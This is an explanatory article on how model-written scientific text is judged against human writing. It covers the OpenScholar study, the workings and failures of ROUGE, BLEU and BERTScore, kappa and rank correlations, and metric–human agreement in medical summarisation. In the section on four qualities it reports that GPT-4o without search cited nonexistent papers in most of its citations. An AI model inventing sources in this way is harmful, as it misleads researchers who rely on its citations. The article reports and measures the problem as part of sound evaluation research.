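# Judging model-written scientific text against human writing: what automatic metrics and human ratings can and cannot show

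## What is compared, and what a score is supposed to measure

Evaluators judge the scientific text that large language models write for researchers, usually by comparing it with human writing. Some run software that counts the words a machine text shares with a human one. Others ask scientists which of two texts they prefer, or have a second language model choose. Each method produces a score, and evaluators often call all of these scores "quality", although they measure different things.

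Asai, He and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison in *OpenScholar*. Their system, also called OpenScholar, searches 45 million open-access papers and gives the relevant passages to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. To test it, they had doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers write 108 questions about the literature in their own fields, then answer them under timed conditions without using a language model. One question was which recent experiments had verified the Casimir force, a weak force between closely spaced surfaces in a vacuum, at the micro- and nanoscale. The scientist described three experiments, the oldest from 2017. OpenScholar, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, listed more experiments in more detail, but where it gave a year for a cited paper, the year was between 2006 and 2012.

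An expert who did not know which answer was which gave both full marks for organisation and coverage, but preferred the human's. The expert took one point off the machine's answer for relevance because the experiments it described were too outdated for a question about recent progress. Over the whole set, however, experts preferred the machine's answer in 70% of comparisons. Human answers took 57 minutes on average and ran to about 290 words, while the machine took a minute and a half to write 716 words.

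Evaluators make similar comparisons for related-work sections (the part of a paper that places it among earlier ones), revised paragraphs, research proposals, peer reviews, full papers, and review articles like those *Automated literature research and review-generation method based on large language models* aims to produce. They can compare a generated related-work section with the one the paper's authors wrote, but a proposal has no obvious human counterpart, because two good proposals on the same topic may have hardly a sentence in common.

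### Four qualities

Accuracy is whether the statements in a text are true. Grounding is whether the sources it cites support those statements. Novelty is how far the text's contribution differs from what others have published, regardless of how new it seems to a reader. Writing covers organisation, clarity and flow.

A text can do very well on one of these and very badly on another. Asai and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer the 108 questions without any search. Experts gave its answers 4.63 out of 5 for organisation, 0.4 points more than the answers written by scientists. But an automatic check found that only 0.8% of its citations supported their statement (citation precision), and that citations supported only 0.6% of the statements that needed a source (citation recall). The scientists' answers reached 44% and 42%, which is probably too low because the software checked each sentence alone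 and missed support from a citation in a neighbouring sentence. GPT-4o had the more basic problem of citing papers that did not exist, which made up 79% of the papers it cited on a separate set of computer science questions and 95% on a biomedicine set. This was a 2024 model without retrieval, and OpenScholar's own smaller model, which did search, invented none.

Accuracy and grounding are also separate qualities. A true statement may cite a paper about something else, and a faithful report of a paper repeats that paper's errors. Novelty is not always desirable, and a literature review that is accurate, well grounded and well written would not be marked down for adding no new idea. Readers also want more than these four qualities. The expert complained that the Casimir answer did not give what the question asked for, and many evaluators also score relevance and coverage to catch such failures.

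### Reference text and human baseline

The OpenScholar study used the 108 human answers in two ways. In the expert comparison, they were a human baseline. Scientists scored them by the same rubric (a written list of criteria) as the machine's answers, and the human answers mostly lost. In the automated scoring, they were reference texts. Asai and colleagues gave them to Prometheus, a language model trained to grade writing, as the standard for marking the machine's answers. A reference text is not itself graded, and the study reports no Prometheus marks for the human answers.

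A score of 40 out of 100 for a machine text's similarity to a reference doesn't show that humans write better, because no human text was scored alongside it. A machine text that improves on its reference also departs from it, which lowers its similarity score. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) describes an example, a 2022 study by Goyal and colleagues in which people preferred summaries by GPT-3, an early large model, but metrics based on reference texts gave those summaries lower scores.

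Evaluators use several kinds of measures. Overlap metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU count the words and word sequences that a text shares with a reference text. Embedding metrics such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of the two texts. Expert ratings come from people with research experience in the subject, who either mark texts on a scale or choose between two texts, which is called a pairwise preference. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to give the same kinds of marks or preferences. In a citation check, a person or a program compares each statement with the source it cites. To assess novelty, evaluators either ask experts or use software to search the published literature for similar ideas.

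### Reliability and validity

*How we do things with words* (2019), a guide to text analysis for social scientists, defines reliability as how consistent a tool's results are, and validity as how well the tool measures what it is supposed to measure. With human raters, reliability depends largely on whether two people give the same text the same verdict.

A measure can be perfectly reliable without being valid. Two assistants who count the words in an answer will always agree, but the count doesn't measure accuracy. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reviews tests of AI agents and cites one in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Markers who applied that test's pass rule would agree on every one of those passes, but by Caban's argument their agreement would only reproduce the test's error.

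Length is an obvious possible confounder when experts compare scientific texts. OpenScholar's GPT-4o answers were 2.4 times as long as the human ones, and experts who mistake length for thoroughness can agree with each other even though their ratings measure length. To check this, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o cut its answers to 50 of the questions to about 333 words and repeated the comparison. Experts preferred the shortened answers to the human ones or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full-length answers over the whole set. Length therefore explains little of the preference, at least in this study.

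In measurement theory, discriminant evidence shows that a score does not change with things it is not meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), following Jacobs and Wallach, lists this as one of seven components of validity. Among the others, content validity requires the score to cover every relevant aspect of the quality being measured, convergent validity requires it to rise and fall with other measures of that quality, and predictive validity requires it to predict something observable that the quality should affect. Agreement between raters does not establish any of these.

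*How we do things with words* argues that where no objective fact determines the right label, a match between a machine's scores and human labels is better evidence of reliability than of validity. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examined ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark that grew out of the computer-science part of the OpenScholar benchmark, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026). Its LLM judge scores, among other things, whether a report covers the points a good answer needs. In a small test with 60 pairs of reports, experts' overall preferences matched the judge's coverage scores only 25% of the time. When the same experts rated coverage itself, the match rose to 58%, although the judge's scores had not changed. Overall preference was a poor measure of coverage, and an evaluator who had collected only preferences could have blamed the judge for the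 low match.

### Agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of reliability is the percentage of items on which two raters agree. It overstates their consistency, because raters who assign labels at random will also coincide some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

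*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, so $p_o$ is 0.85. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%. Random labelling at those rates would produce agreement in $0.30 \times 0.45 + 0.70 \times 0.55 = 0.52$ of cases. Kappa is then $(0.85 - 0.52)/(1 - 0.52)$, or 0.69. With only 20 traces, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.38 to 1.00.

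Kappa can be very low even when percentage agreement is high, as may happen in citation checks if one label dominates. Suppose two people check 100 citations. Both call 85 of them supported and one unsupported, and each calls a further seven unsupported that the other accepts. They agree on 86%. But each has said "supported" 92 times, so chance alone would yield 85% agreement, and kappa is 0.05. Although the check is meant to find unsupported citations, the two have shown almost no shared ability to do so.

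Percent agreement and kappa should not be compared directly. Hwang and colleagues list one benchmark whose raters agreed 84% of the time and another with a kappa of 0.87. If raters choose between two verdicts and use each equally often, 84% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.68. Agreement also depends on how ties are counted. In Hwang and colleagues' own study, experts agreed on 55% of pairs when one expert's tie and another's clear preference counted as disagreement, and on 82.9% under a more lenient rule.

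Many papers label kappa values above 0.41 "moderate" and those above 0.61 "substantial". The labels come from the Landis–Koch scale, which was made for human raters in behavioural science, and Caban objects that they have no special authority in the evaluation of AI. Low agreement can also arise when careful raters value different things. Hwang and colleagues found that one expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another expert gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims.

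### Rank correlation

Kappa compares labels, so evaluators use a rank correlation to compare orderings, such as how a metric and human judges rank four writing systems. Kendall's tau is based on how many pairs the two rankings put in the same order. Suppose the judges rank the systems A, B, C, D and the metric ranks them A, C, B, D. Four systems form six pairs. The rankings agree on five and disagree on one (B and C), so tau is $(5 - 1)/6$, or 0.67. A tau of 1 means identical order, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed order. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.40 means that 70% of the pairs are in the same order. A variant called tau-b adjusts for ties.

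Spearman's rho, another common choice, compares each item's position in the two rankings. It gives 0.80 for the same two rankings, so rho and tau values are not interchangeable. Pearson's correlation uses the raw scores and measures how closely they follow a straight line.

### Ranking systems and judging single texts

Evaluators can compute any of these correlations at two levels, and *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives the formulas. Let $x_i$ be the metric's scores for the texts that several systems wrote on question $i$, $z_i$ the human scores for the same texts, and $C$ the correlation of choice. Then, over $n$ questions,

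$$r_{\text{system}} = C(\bar{x}, \bar{z}), \qquad r_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(x_i, z_i)$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{z}$ hold each system's average over all the questions. The system-level correlation averages first and correlates afterwards. The single-text correlation does it the other way round.

Averaging scores before comparing them makes a large difference, because averaging reduces random error. Suppose every text by system A is half a point better than its rival by system B, and the metric's score for each text has a random error with a standard deviation of two points. On a single pair, the metric picks the better text 57% of the time. Averaged over 100 pairs, with the same error per text, it ranks A above B 96% of the time. The metric is therefore adequate for choosing between the two systems but nearly useless to an editor judging a single manuscript.

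Published results also show closer agreement with human judgements for systems than for individual texts. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a test with general rather than scientific questions, BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated above 0.85 with human judgements of correctness across systems, but correlations for individual answers were generally lower. Hwang and colleagues compared an LLM judge with experts on scientific reports and measured a tau-b of 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for single reports.

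A good system-level correlation depends on which systems are compared, since even a weak metric can tell a very good system from a very bad one. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, looked only at pairs of news-summary systems less than half a ROUGE point apart, the typical size of a published improvement. For those pairs, the metric's ranking had almost no correlation with the human one. More texts would not necessarily have helped, because averaging reduces random error but not systematic error. If a metric adds a point to every long text, the wordiest system still comes out ahead after ten thousand texts, with a very narrow confidence interval.

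## How overlap and similarity metrics compute a score

An automatic metric's systematic errors come from its formula, so it helps to work through the common formulas by hand. ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore predate today's language models, but evaluators still use them. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for machine-written peer reviews, uses all three to measure how closely a generated review resembles a human one.

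### ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 to score machine-written summaries against human-written ones, and tested it on short summaries of news. The software first splits both texts into tokens, which in the example below are lower-case words and numbers without punctuation. An n-gram is *n* consecutive tokens, so "mortality" is a unigram and "reduce mortality" is a bigram.

Suppose the reference text is "The drug did not reduce mortality in adults over 65" (ten tokens), and the machine text, called the candidate, is "The drug did reduce mortality in adults over 65" (nine tokens). The candidate differs by only one word, but its meaning is the opposite.

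ROUGE-1 compares unigrams. Precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, here 9 out of 9. Recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate, here 9 out of 10. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.9}{1 + 0.9} \approx 0.95$$

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. The one-word candidate "the" would have perfect precision but a recall of 0.1, so its F1 would be 0.18.

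ROUGE-2 does the same with bigrams. The candidate has eight and the reference has nine. They share seven, because dropping "not" removes "did not" and "not reduce" and creates "did reduce". Precision is 7/8, recall is 7/9 and F1 is 0.82.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is its length divided by the candidate's length, and recall is its length divided by the reference's length. All nine candidate tokens occur in the reference in the same order, so ROUGE-L is also 0.95.

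A second candidate reads, "Among older patients, deaths were no less frequent with treatment." This is a fair paraphrase of the reference, though vaguer about age. It scores 0 on every version of ROUGE because it shares no token with the reference.

ROUGE has many versions, and users can also choose to strip word endings or ignore common words. Cohan and Goharian (2016), in *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles*, describe versions that give extra credit for unbroken matches or allow gaps inside bigrams. They complain that researchers usually report one or two versions, chosen arbitrarily. ROUGE originally measured only recall, and adding text to a summary can raise recall but never lower it. Later versions of the software added precision, but according to Cohan and Goharian, nobody reported checking the metric against human judgements again when that happened.

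### BLEU

Papineni and colleagues published BLEU in 2002 for machine translation. They wanted a quick substitute for human evaluation, which was too slow and expensive to repeat after every change to a system. BLEU measures precision for n-grams of one to four tokens, takes the geometric mean and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

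Here $p_n$ is the precision for n-grams of length $n$, $c$ is the length of the candidate and $r$ is the length of the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so repeating a correct word doesn't raise the score. The penalty is there because precision alone would favour very short texts.

For the reversed sentence, the four precisions are 9/9, 7/8, 5/7 and 3/6, and their geometric mean is 0.75. The candidate is one token shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty is $e^{1-10/9}$, or 0.89. Multiplying the two gives a BLEU score of 0.67. Some software also counts the full stop as a token, which would raise the score to 0.71, so BLEU scores are comparable only if the software splits the text in the same way.

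BLEU's designers meant it for a whole test set, and the software adds up the matches over all sentences before it divides. Scored alone, a sentence often has no matching run of four tokens, which makes the geometric mean zero however good the sentence is. To score one sentence, evaluators use a smoothed variant that avoids this.

BLEU's designers also expected several references for each text, because translators choose different words. A candidate gets credit for matching any of the references. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) showed that this leaves the metric very permissive about word order. In one example, an 18-token translation has ten bigrams that match one of four references. Cutting the sentence between neighbouring tokens that do not form a matching bigram leaves eight pieces, which can be rearranged without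 losing a match. That allows at least $(18-10)! = 40{,}320$ arrangements with a similar score, most of them nonsense. For some longer sentences the number exceeded $10^{73}$. Texts closer to a reference have fewer such arrangements.

### What small changes do to the scores

The table below gives ROUGE F1 and unsmoothed BLEU scores for seven candidates, all compared with "The drug did not reduce mortality in adults over 65".

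| Candidate | Change | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug did reduce mortality in adults over 65. | Finding reversed | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| The drug did not reduce mortality adults over 65. | "in" missing | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| The drug did not reduce mortality in adults over 85. | Wrong age | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| In adults over 65, the drug did not reduce mortality. | Same words, new order | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
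| The drug did not reduce mortality in adults over 65 in two large randomised trials. | Detail added | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Among older patients, deaths were no less frequent with treatment. | Paraphrase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 over adults in mortality reduce not did drug the. | Words in reverse order | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

All four metrics give the same score to the sentence missing "in" and the sentence missing "not". A reader would correct the first error without noticing, but the second reverses the finding and could affect how a doctor treats patients. The sentence with extra detail scores lower than the reversed finding on every metric, even though it is more useful than the reference if the detail is true.

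Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators*, describe the same failures in general terms. The metrics can give high scores to sentences with opposite meanings and low scores to paraphrases, and the simplest versions can also give high scores to scrambled text. Using longer n-grams lowers the score for scrambled text, as the zeros in the last row show, but it also requires a closer match in wording, so the paraphrase still scores low.

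### BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to give credit for paraphrases. They point out that, for the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity.

A language model such as BERT first reads each text and turns every token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The embedding is contextual, which means that the same word gets different numbers in different sentences. The software then compares every token in one text with every token in the other by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Matching is greedy, so each token takes its most similar counterpart, even if another token has already taken it. If $x_i$ are the reference's embeddings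 and $\hat{x}_j$ the candidate's, all scaled to length 1, then

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} \max_{j}\, x_i^{\top}\hat{x}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{j} \max_{i}\, x_i^{\top}\hat{x}_j$$

and F1 combines the two as before. "Deaths" can now count as a near match for "mortality", and the paraphrase no longer scores zero.

Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 pairs of translations and references from most to least similar, using human judgments and then each metric. In one pair, the reference said that the retailer Kingfisher was "closing 60 B&Q outlets across the country", and the translation said it would close 60 "stores nationwide". This pair ranked 38th by human judgment, 125th by BERTScore and 530th by sentence-level BLEU. BERTScore does not fully correct for differences in wording, however. The pair "multiple variables at play" and "several variables play a role" ranked 30th by human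 judgment but 446th by BERTScore.

Raw BERTScores are also easy to misread, because even unrelated sentences score high. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled score, $(\text{raw score}-b)/(1-b)$, where the baseline $b$ is the average score of a million random sentence pairs. In their results for German-to-English translation, a raw F1 of 0.943 becomes 0.664 after rescaling, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. With that model, a raw score of 0.84 would be barely above the average for random sentence pairs.

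### Negation, numbers and direction

BERTScore averages over tokens, so one decisive word has little influence. To use invented figures, suppose that the nine shared words in the reversed sentence each match at 0.98, and that the closest match for "not" in the candidate is 0.5. Recall is then 0.93, precision 0.98 and F1 about 0.96. The paraphrase would need an average similarity above 0.96 to score higher, even though every word in it is matched to a near-synonym rather than to the same word. Omitting "not" could lower the score much further only if it also substantially changed the embeddings of the surrounding words.

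In practice, negating a sentence seems to change BERT-based similarity scores too little. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) reviews several tests in which BERT-based metrics rated sentences and their negations as highly similar. In one earlier experiment, BERT completed a sentence with the same category word with or without "not" in it.

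Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, gave language models the abstracts of the studies behind 81 medical meta-analyses, had the models write the conclusions, and compared these with the published ones. In a second run, the researchers negated the factual claims in the abstracts, and the models wrote false conclusions based on this false evidence. A panel of LLM judges scored the conclusions between 2.6 and 3.2 out of 5 in the first run and about 1 in the second. BERTScore stayed near 0.84. It was slightly higher in the second run for five of the seven model set-ups, but the differences were smaller than the standard errors.

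Opposites are hard to distinguish using embedding-based metrics for a related reason. Embedding models learn the meaning of words from their contexts, and "increased" and "decreased" occur in much the same contexts. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) gives the example of "happiness" and "anger", whose embeddings lie close together in otherwise identical sentences.

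Reordering the words of a sentence can also reverse a relation, as when "flights from New York to Florida" becomes "flights from Florida to New York". Zhang and colleagues tested metrics on a mix of such word swaps and genuine paraphrases. They measured the probability that a genuine paraphrase scores higher than a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. BLEU reached 0.53, ROUGE-L 0.54 and BERTScore 0.69. BERTScore is clearly better than the other two, but in many cases it would still score a sentence that changes "A causes B" to "B causes A" above a genuine paraphrase.

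In the ranking of 560 translations, people put one 558th because it had replaced "German" with "English" in a sentence about language skills, but BERTScore put it 131st. BERTScore also handles numbers poorly. It ranked a translation that had converted a man's height from feet to metres only 551st. *FinNuE* (2025) tested BERTScore on financial sentences with altered figures. In the easiest test, the metric had to score a sentence with a figure close to the original above one with a more distant figure. It did so in 83% to 92% of cases, depending on how the figures had been altered. It failed almost completely when the test compared scores across different sentence pairs.

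*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) describes a search for edits that damage a text without lowering its BERTScore. Many of these edits swapped numbers, dates or pronouns, and in some examples the score rose by a fraction of a percent. Such a search finds the worst cases. When the researchers turned the swaps into general rules, the score failed to drop on only part of the data.

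Training can fix a particular weakness in a metric. Anschütz and colleagues trained a small version of BLEURT, another BERT-based metric, on tens of thousands of negated and paraphrased sentence pairs. On a diagnostic set of translation errors, this version's sensitivity to negation was 0.93, compared with 0.15 for the standard BLEURT-20. Its sensitivity to replaced numbers was only 0.09, compared with 0.05 for BLEURT-20. An evaluator who needs the score to reflect every kind of factual change would have to test each kind separately.

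### Limits that follow from the formulas

All of these formulas take two inputs, the candidate and the reference. They don't use the papers that a literature review cites or any other source of facts, so the score can't measure grounding or factual accuracy. If the reference contains an error, a candidate that repeats it scores higher than an otherwise identical candidate that corrects it.

ROUGE and BLEU give every token the same weight, so each token affects the score less as a text gets longer. In a 300-word text that otherwise copies its reference exactly, a missing "not" lowers ROUGE-1 from 1 to 0.998. BERTScore has an optional setting that gives more weight to words that are rare in the references. This makes the score more sensitive to technical terms but less sensitive to negation, because "not" is common. If "not" appears in 20% of the reference sentences and "mortality" in 2%, "mortality"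 counts about 2.4 times as much.

Scientific writing also has many ways to name the same thing. Cohan and Goharian's annotators found both "IDH1/2" and "isocitrate dehydrogenase 1 & 2" in human summaries of one biomedical article. Both names refer to the same enzymes but share at most a digit. Authors also organise whole texts differently. One might arrange a related-work section by method and another by date, and if either section is the only reference, the other loses points for each phrase and paper it doesn't share. Using more references reduces the problem, since evaluators using ROUGE and BERTScore usually keep a candidate's best score against any of them. But *References Matter* (2025) found that how summarisation systems ranked by ROUGE depended strongly on which references the evaluator chose. Rankings by metrics based more on meaning were more stable.

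A copy of the reference always gets the maximum score of 1, so no candidate can score higher than its reference. Once a candidate contains everything in the reference, each further token lowers its precision.

### Where the metrics are useful

Overlap and similarity metrics are quick to compute. Zhang and colleagues scored 2,998 translated sentences with BERTScore in 15.6 seconds on a single consumer graphics card, and a standard BLEU program took 5.4 seconds. A developer can run these metrics after every change to a system, which would be impractical with expert raters.

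ROUGE and BLEU also give the same score every time for the same texts, software and settings. BERTScore depends on which language model supplies the embeddings and which layer they are taken from. Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models and found no configuration that was clearly best, so a BERTScore means little unless the model and layer are reported with it.

Gross failures, such as an empty answer, a text in the wrong language or a summary of the wrong paper, get very low scores because they share very little with the reference. Random pairs of sentences have a BLEU score of around zero. A good paraphrase can also score low, so a low score is a reason to read the text before rejecting it.

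Overlap is most informative when the task allows little variation in wording. If a system has to copy a paper's title or the name of a dataset, almost any difference is an error. When a model copy-edits a paragraph, overlap with the original measures how much the model changed the text, but not whether the changes improved it. Answers to open scientific questions, by contrast, are free-form, and D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch (2025) argue in *YESciEval* that this limits the use of BLEU and ROUGE for evaluating them.

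## How well these metrics agree with human judges

Even a crude metric may rank texts much as people do, so researchers test metrics by comparing their scores with human judgements. ROUGE scores correlated strongly with human assessments of news summaries from the Document Understanding Conferences of 2001 to 2003, and ROUGE soon became the standard metric for summaries of every kind. Cohan and Goharian point out that researchers adopted it for scientific papers, social media and question answering without much evidence that it worked in those areas.

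### From news to scientific articles

Cohan and Goharian tested ROUGE on 20 biomedical articles, each with four human summaries. They ran nine established summarisation programs on the articles, then compared how ROUGE and the partly manual pyramid method ranked the programs. For the pyramid method, two annotators marked small units of content in the human summaries, such as "cell mutation" and "DNA methylation". Each unit's weight is the number of human summaries that contain it. A machine summary's pyramid score is the total weight of the units it contains, divided by the highest total possible for that number of units.

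ROUGE's agreement with the pyramid scores depends heavily on the version used. Across the 21 versions tested, the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) ranged from 0.12 to 0.84. It was only 0.17 for ROUGE-1, which counts single words, 0.26 for ROUGE-L, 0.70 for ROUGE-2 and 0.84 for ROUGE-3.

Cohan and Goharian blame the weak results on paraphrase and varied terminology. That doesn't explain why ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-3, which require a closer match in wording, did better. A likely reason is that the programs selected existing sentences, in most cases from the article itself. Most of the summaries therefore used the article's vocabulary, so a single word such as "cell" would appear in almost any of them, whereas a run of two or three words identifies a particular finding. Today's language models write their own sentences, so the advantage of ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-3 may not carry over to them.

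The same study proposed a replacement called SERA, which treats each summary as a search query. If the machine summary and the human summary retrieve the same biomedical articles, they are probably about the same things, even if they share few words. One version, which used only noun phrases and the top five results, ranked the programs exactly as the pyramid scores did. It was the best of twelve versions tested on a small set of programs, so the exact match was probably partly luck, but even the worst version had a rho of 0.62.

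### Systems with similar scores

Correlations like these cover all the systems in a test, including pairs that are easy to tell apart. Deutsch and colleagues compared ROUGE scores with human ratings for news-summary systems, using two sets of summaries. Over all pairs of systems, Kendall's tau between ROUGE and the human ratings was 0.45 in one set and 0.73 in the other. For pairs less than half a ROUGE point apart, it was 0.08 and 0. A tau of 0.08 means that the ROUGE scores and human ratings gave the same order for 54% of the pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

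BERTScore had the same problem, though less severely. In the first set, its tau fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the 20% of pairs with the closest scores.

These estimates are rough. The first set has 16 systems, which form 120 pairs, and only about 24 pairs were within half a ROUGE point. People had rated 100 summaries per system, which may be too few to tell two similar systems apart, so some of the disagreement could come from noise in the human ranking. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge both problems and offer the figures as their best estimates. They also think that a gap of five to ten ROUGE points usually reflects a real difference, and that a long series of small gains probably adds up to better systems even if many of the individual gains are spurious.

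### Six systems summarising medical evidence

*Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed test on scientific text. It covers six systems, five of them entries in a 2022 competition and one a baseline. The test used reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. Each system received the abstracts of the studies behind a review and wrote the review's conclusions. The review's published conclusions served as the reference text.

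Two annotators with undergraduate training in biomedicine compared 597 machine summaries with their references, answering eight questions about each pair. They judged whether the machine summary was fluent and whether it matched the reference on the population (who was studied), the intervention (which treatment) and the outcome (what was measured). They also recorded the direction of the effect and the strength of the claim in each text. Separately, five raters made 452 pairwise comparisons, choosing which of two machine summaries more accurately reflected the reference, or neither.

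The table gives some of the resulting rankings, where 1 is best. Wang and colleagues designed the PIO-Overlap metric for this task; "PIO" stands for population, intervention and outcome.

| System | ROUGE | BERTScore | PIO-Overlap | Human: PIO match | Human: direction of effect | Human: pairwise preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
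| BART-large | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| LED-base-16k | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| SciSpace | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| BART (baseline) | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

SciSpace came second on ROUGE and first on BERTScore, but last in the pairwise comparisons. ITTC-1, the raters' favourite, came fifth on both metrics.

If there are no ties, Spearman's rho between two such columns is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

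where $d_i$ is the difference between a system's two ranks and $n$ is the number of systems. For six systems this becomes $1 - \sum d_i^2/35$. Between ROUGE and pairwise preference, the differences down the table are 4, −1, 0, 0, −4 and 1. Their squares add up to 34, so rho is $1 - 34/35$, or about 0.03. ROUGE's ranking therefore had practically no relation to the raters' preferences. Between ROUGE and the human ranking on PIO match, the squares add up to 58 and rho is −0.66, which means that systems with higher ROUGE scores tended to do worse at naming the right patients, treatments and outcomes.

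These correlations are based on only six systems, and removing one of them, SciSpace, raises the correlation between ROUGE and preference from 0.03 to 0.40. With six systems, rho must be at least about 0.89 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the −0.66 could easily be chance. The human ranking is also unstable. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the raters' verdicts and re-ranked the systems, the new rankings had an average correlation of only 0.72 with the original.

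The results for single summaries are much stronger evidence, because they cover nearly 600 summaries. ROUGE's correlations with the four human scores (fluency, PIO match, direction of effect and strength of claim) all lay between −0.04 and 0.01, and BERTScore's lay between −0.03 and 0.04. The annotators agreed well on the direction of effect, with a kappa of 0.85 for the references and 0.78 for the machine summaries, so careless annotation can't explain the lack of correlation there. On average, a medical summary that said a treatment worked when the review said it didn't would have scored no lower on either metric.

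### Stock phrases and the terms that matter

Part of the explanation is that the systems had learned how Cochrane conclusions are usually worded. Some seven-word sequences appeared in up to 70% of the generated summaries. Ten-word sequences that recurred across texts were extremely rare in the human conclusions, but over 80% of the summaries from some systems contained one. Up to 90% of the long sequences that the systems repeated, such as "there is insufficient evidence to support the use", also occur in the summaries they were trained on.

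A sentence like this shares words with many Cochrane conclusions, whatever the treatment or disease. The shared words raise its ROUGE score, and Wang and colleagues note that the standard metrics don't penalise the repetition. But the sentence also states a finding, so if the review found that the treatment helps, the conclusion is wrong even though most of the words may still match.

SciSpace first extracted important sentences from the abstracts and then summarised them. By word overlap, 48% of its summaries were closer to one of the input abstracts than to the reference, the highest share of the six systems. A summary that sticks to one study may well describe that study's patients and outcomes instead of those of the whole review, which would be consistent with SciSpace ranking last on PIO match.

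PIO-Overlap ignores the stock phrases and compares only phrases that name a population, an intervention or an outcome. A language model trained on clinical trials marks these phrases in the reference and the machine summary, and the score is the share of the reference's phrases that also occur in the summary. Two phrases match if they have the same label and one contains the other. For single summaries, the score correlated at 0.36 with the human PIO ratings, against −0.01 for ROUGE. It ranked the six systems nearly as the annotators did (a rho of 0.94) and agreed better than ROUGE with the pairwise preferences, at 0.49.

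However, PIO-Overlap doesn't capture whether two texts agree on the direction of the effect. Its correlation with human judgements of that agreement was 0.03, since a summary can name the right drug, patients and outcome and still reverse the result. Delta-EI was designed to capture direction. It uses a classifier to estimate whether the evidence shows an increase, a decrease or no effect, and compares the estimates for the two texts. It didn't correlate with the human judgements of direction either.

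The raters' pairwise preferences had almost no relation to whether the summaries got the direction of the effect right (rank correlation 0.03). Wang and colleagues suggest that problems with fluency or with the population, intervention and outcome (PIO) may be easier to notice or more common. A metric validated only against these preferences could therefore miss reversed findings, as the raters seem to have done.

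The study is also limited because all six systems predate 2023 and none wrote summaries nearly as accurate as the human ones, so we can learn little from the results about how the metrics would rank two good texts. Agreement between the annotators was low on some questions, with a kappa of 0.24 for outcomes and 0.33 for populations. Both groups judged how well a summary matched its reference, not whether it was true or useful to a doctor. That should have helped ROUGE and BERTScore, which also measure similarity to the reference, but they still failed at this task.

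### Revising a scientific paragraph

When a model revises a paragraph, it starts from a text that is already close to the reference. *Identifying Reliable Evaluation Metrics for Scientific Text Revision* (Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues, 2025; corrected January 2026) examines how this affects the metrics. The team took 258 paragraphs that researchers had revised in their own papers and used those revisions as the reference texts. They wrote two instructions for each paragraph, such as to make it more concise, and six language models carried them out. Ten researchers in language technology then compared 1,548 pairs of machine revisions and said which they would rather have in their own paper.

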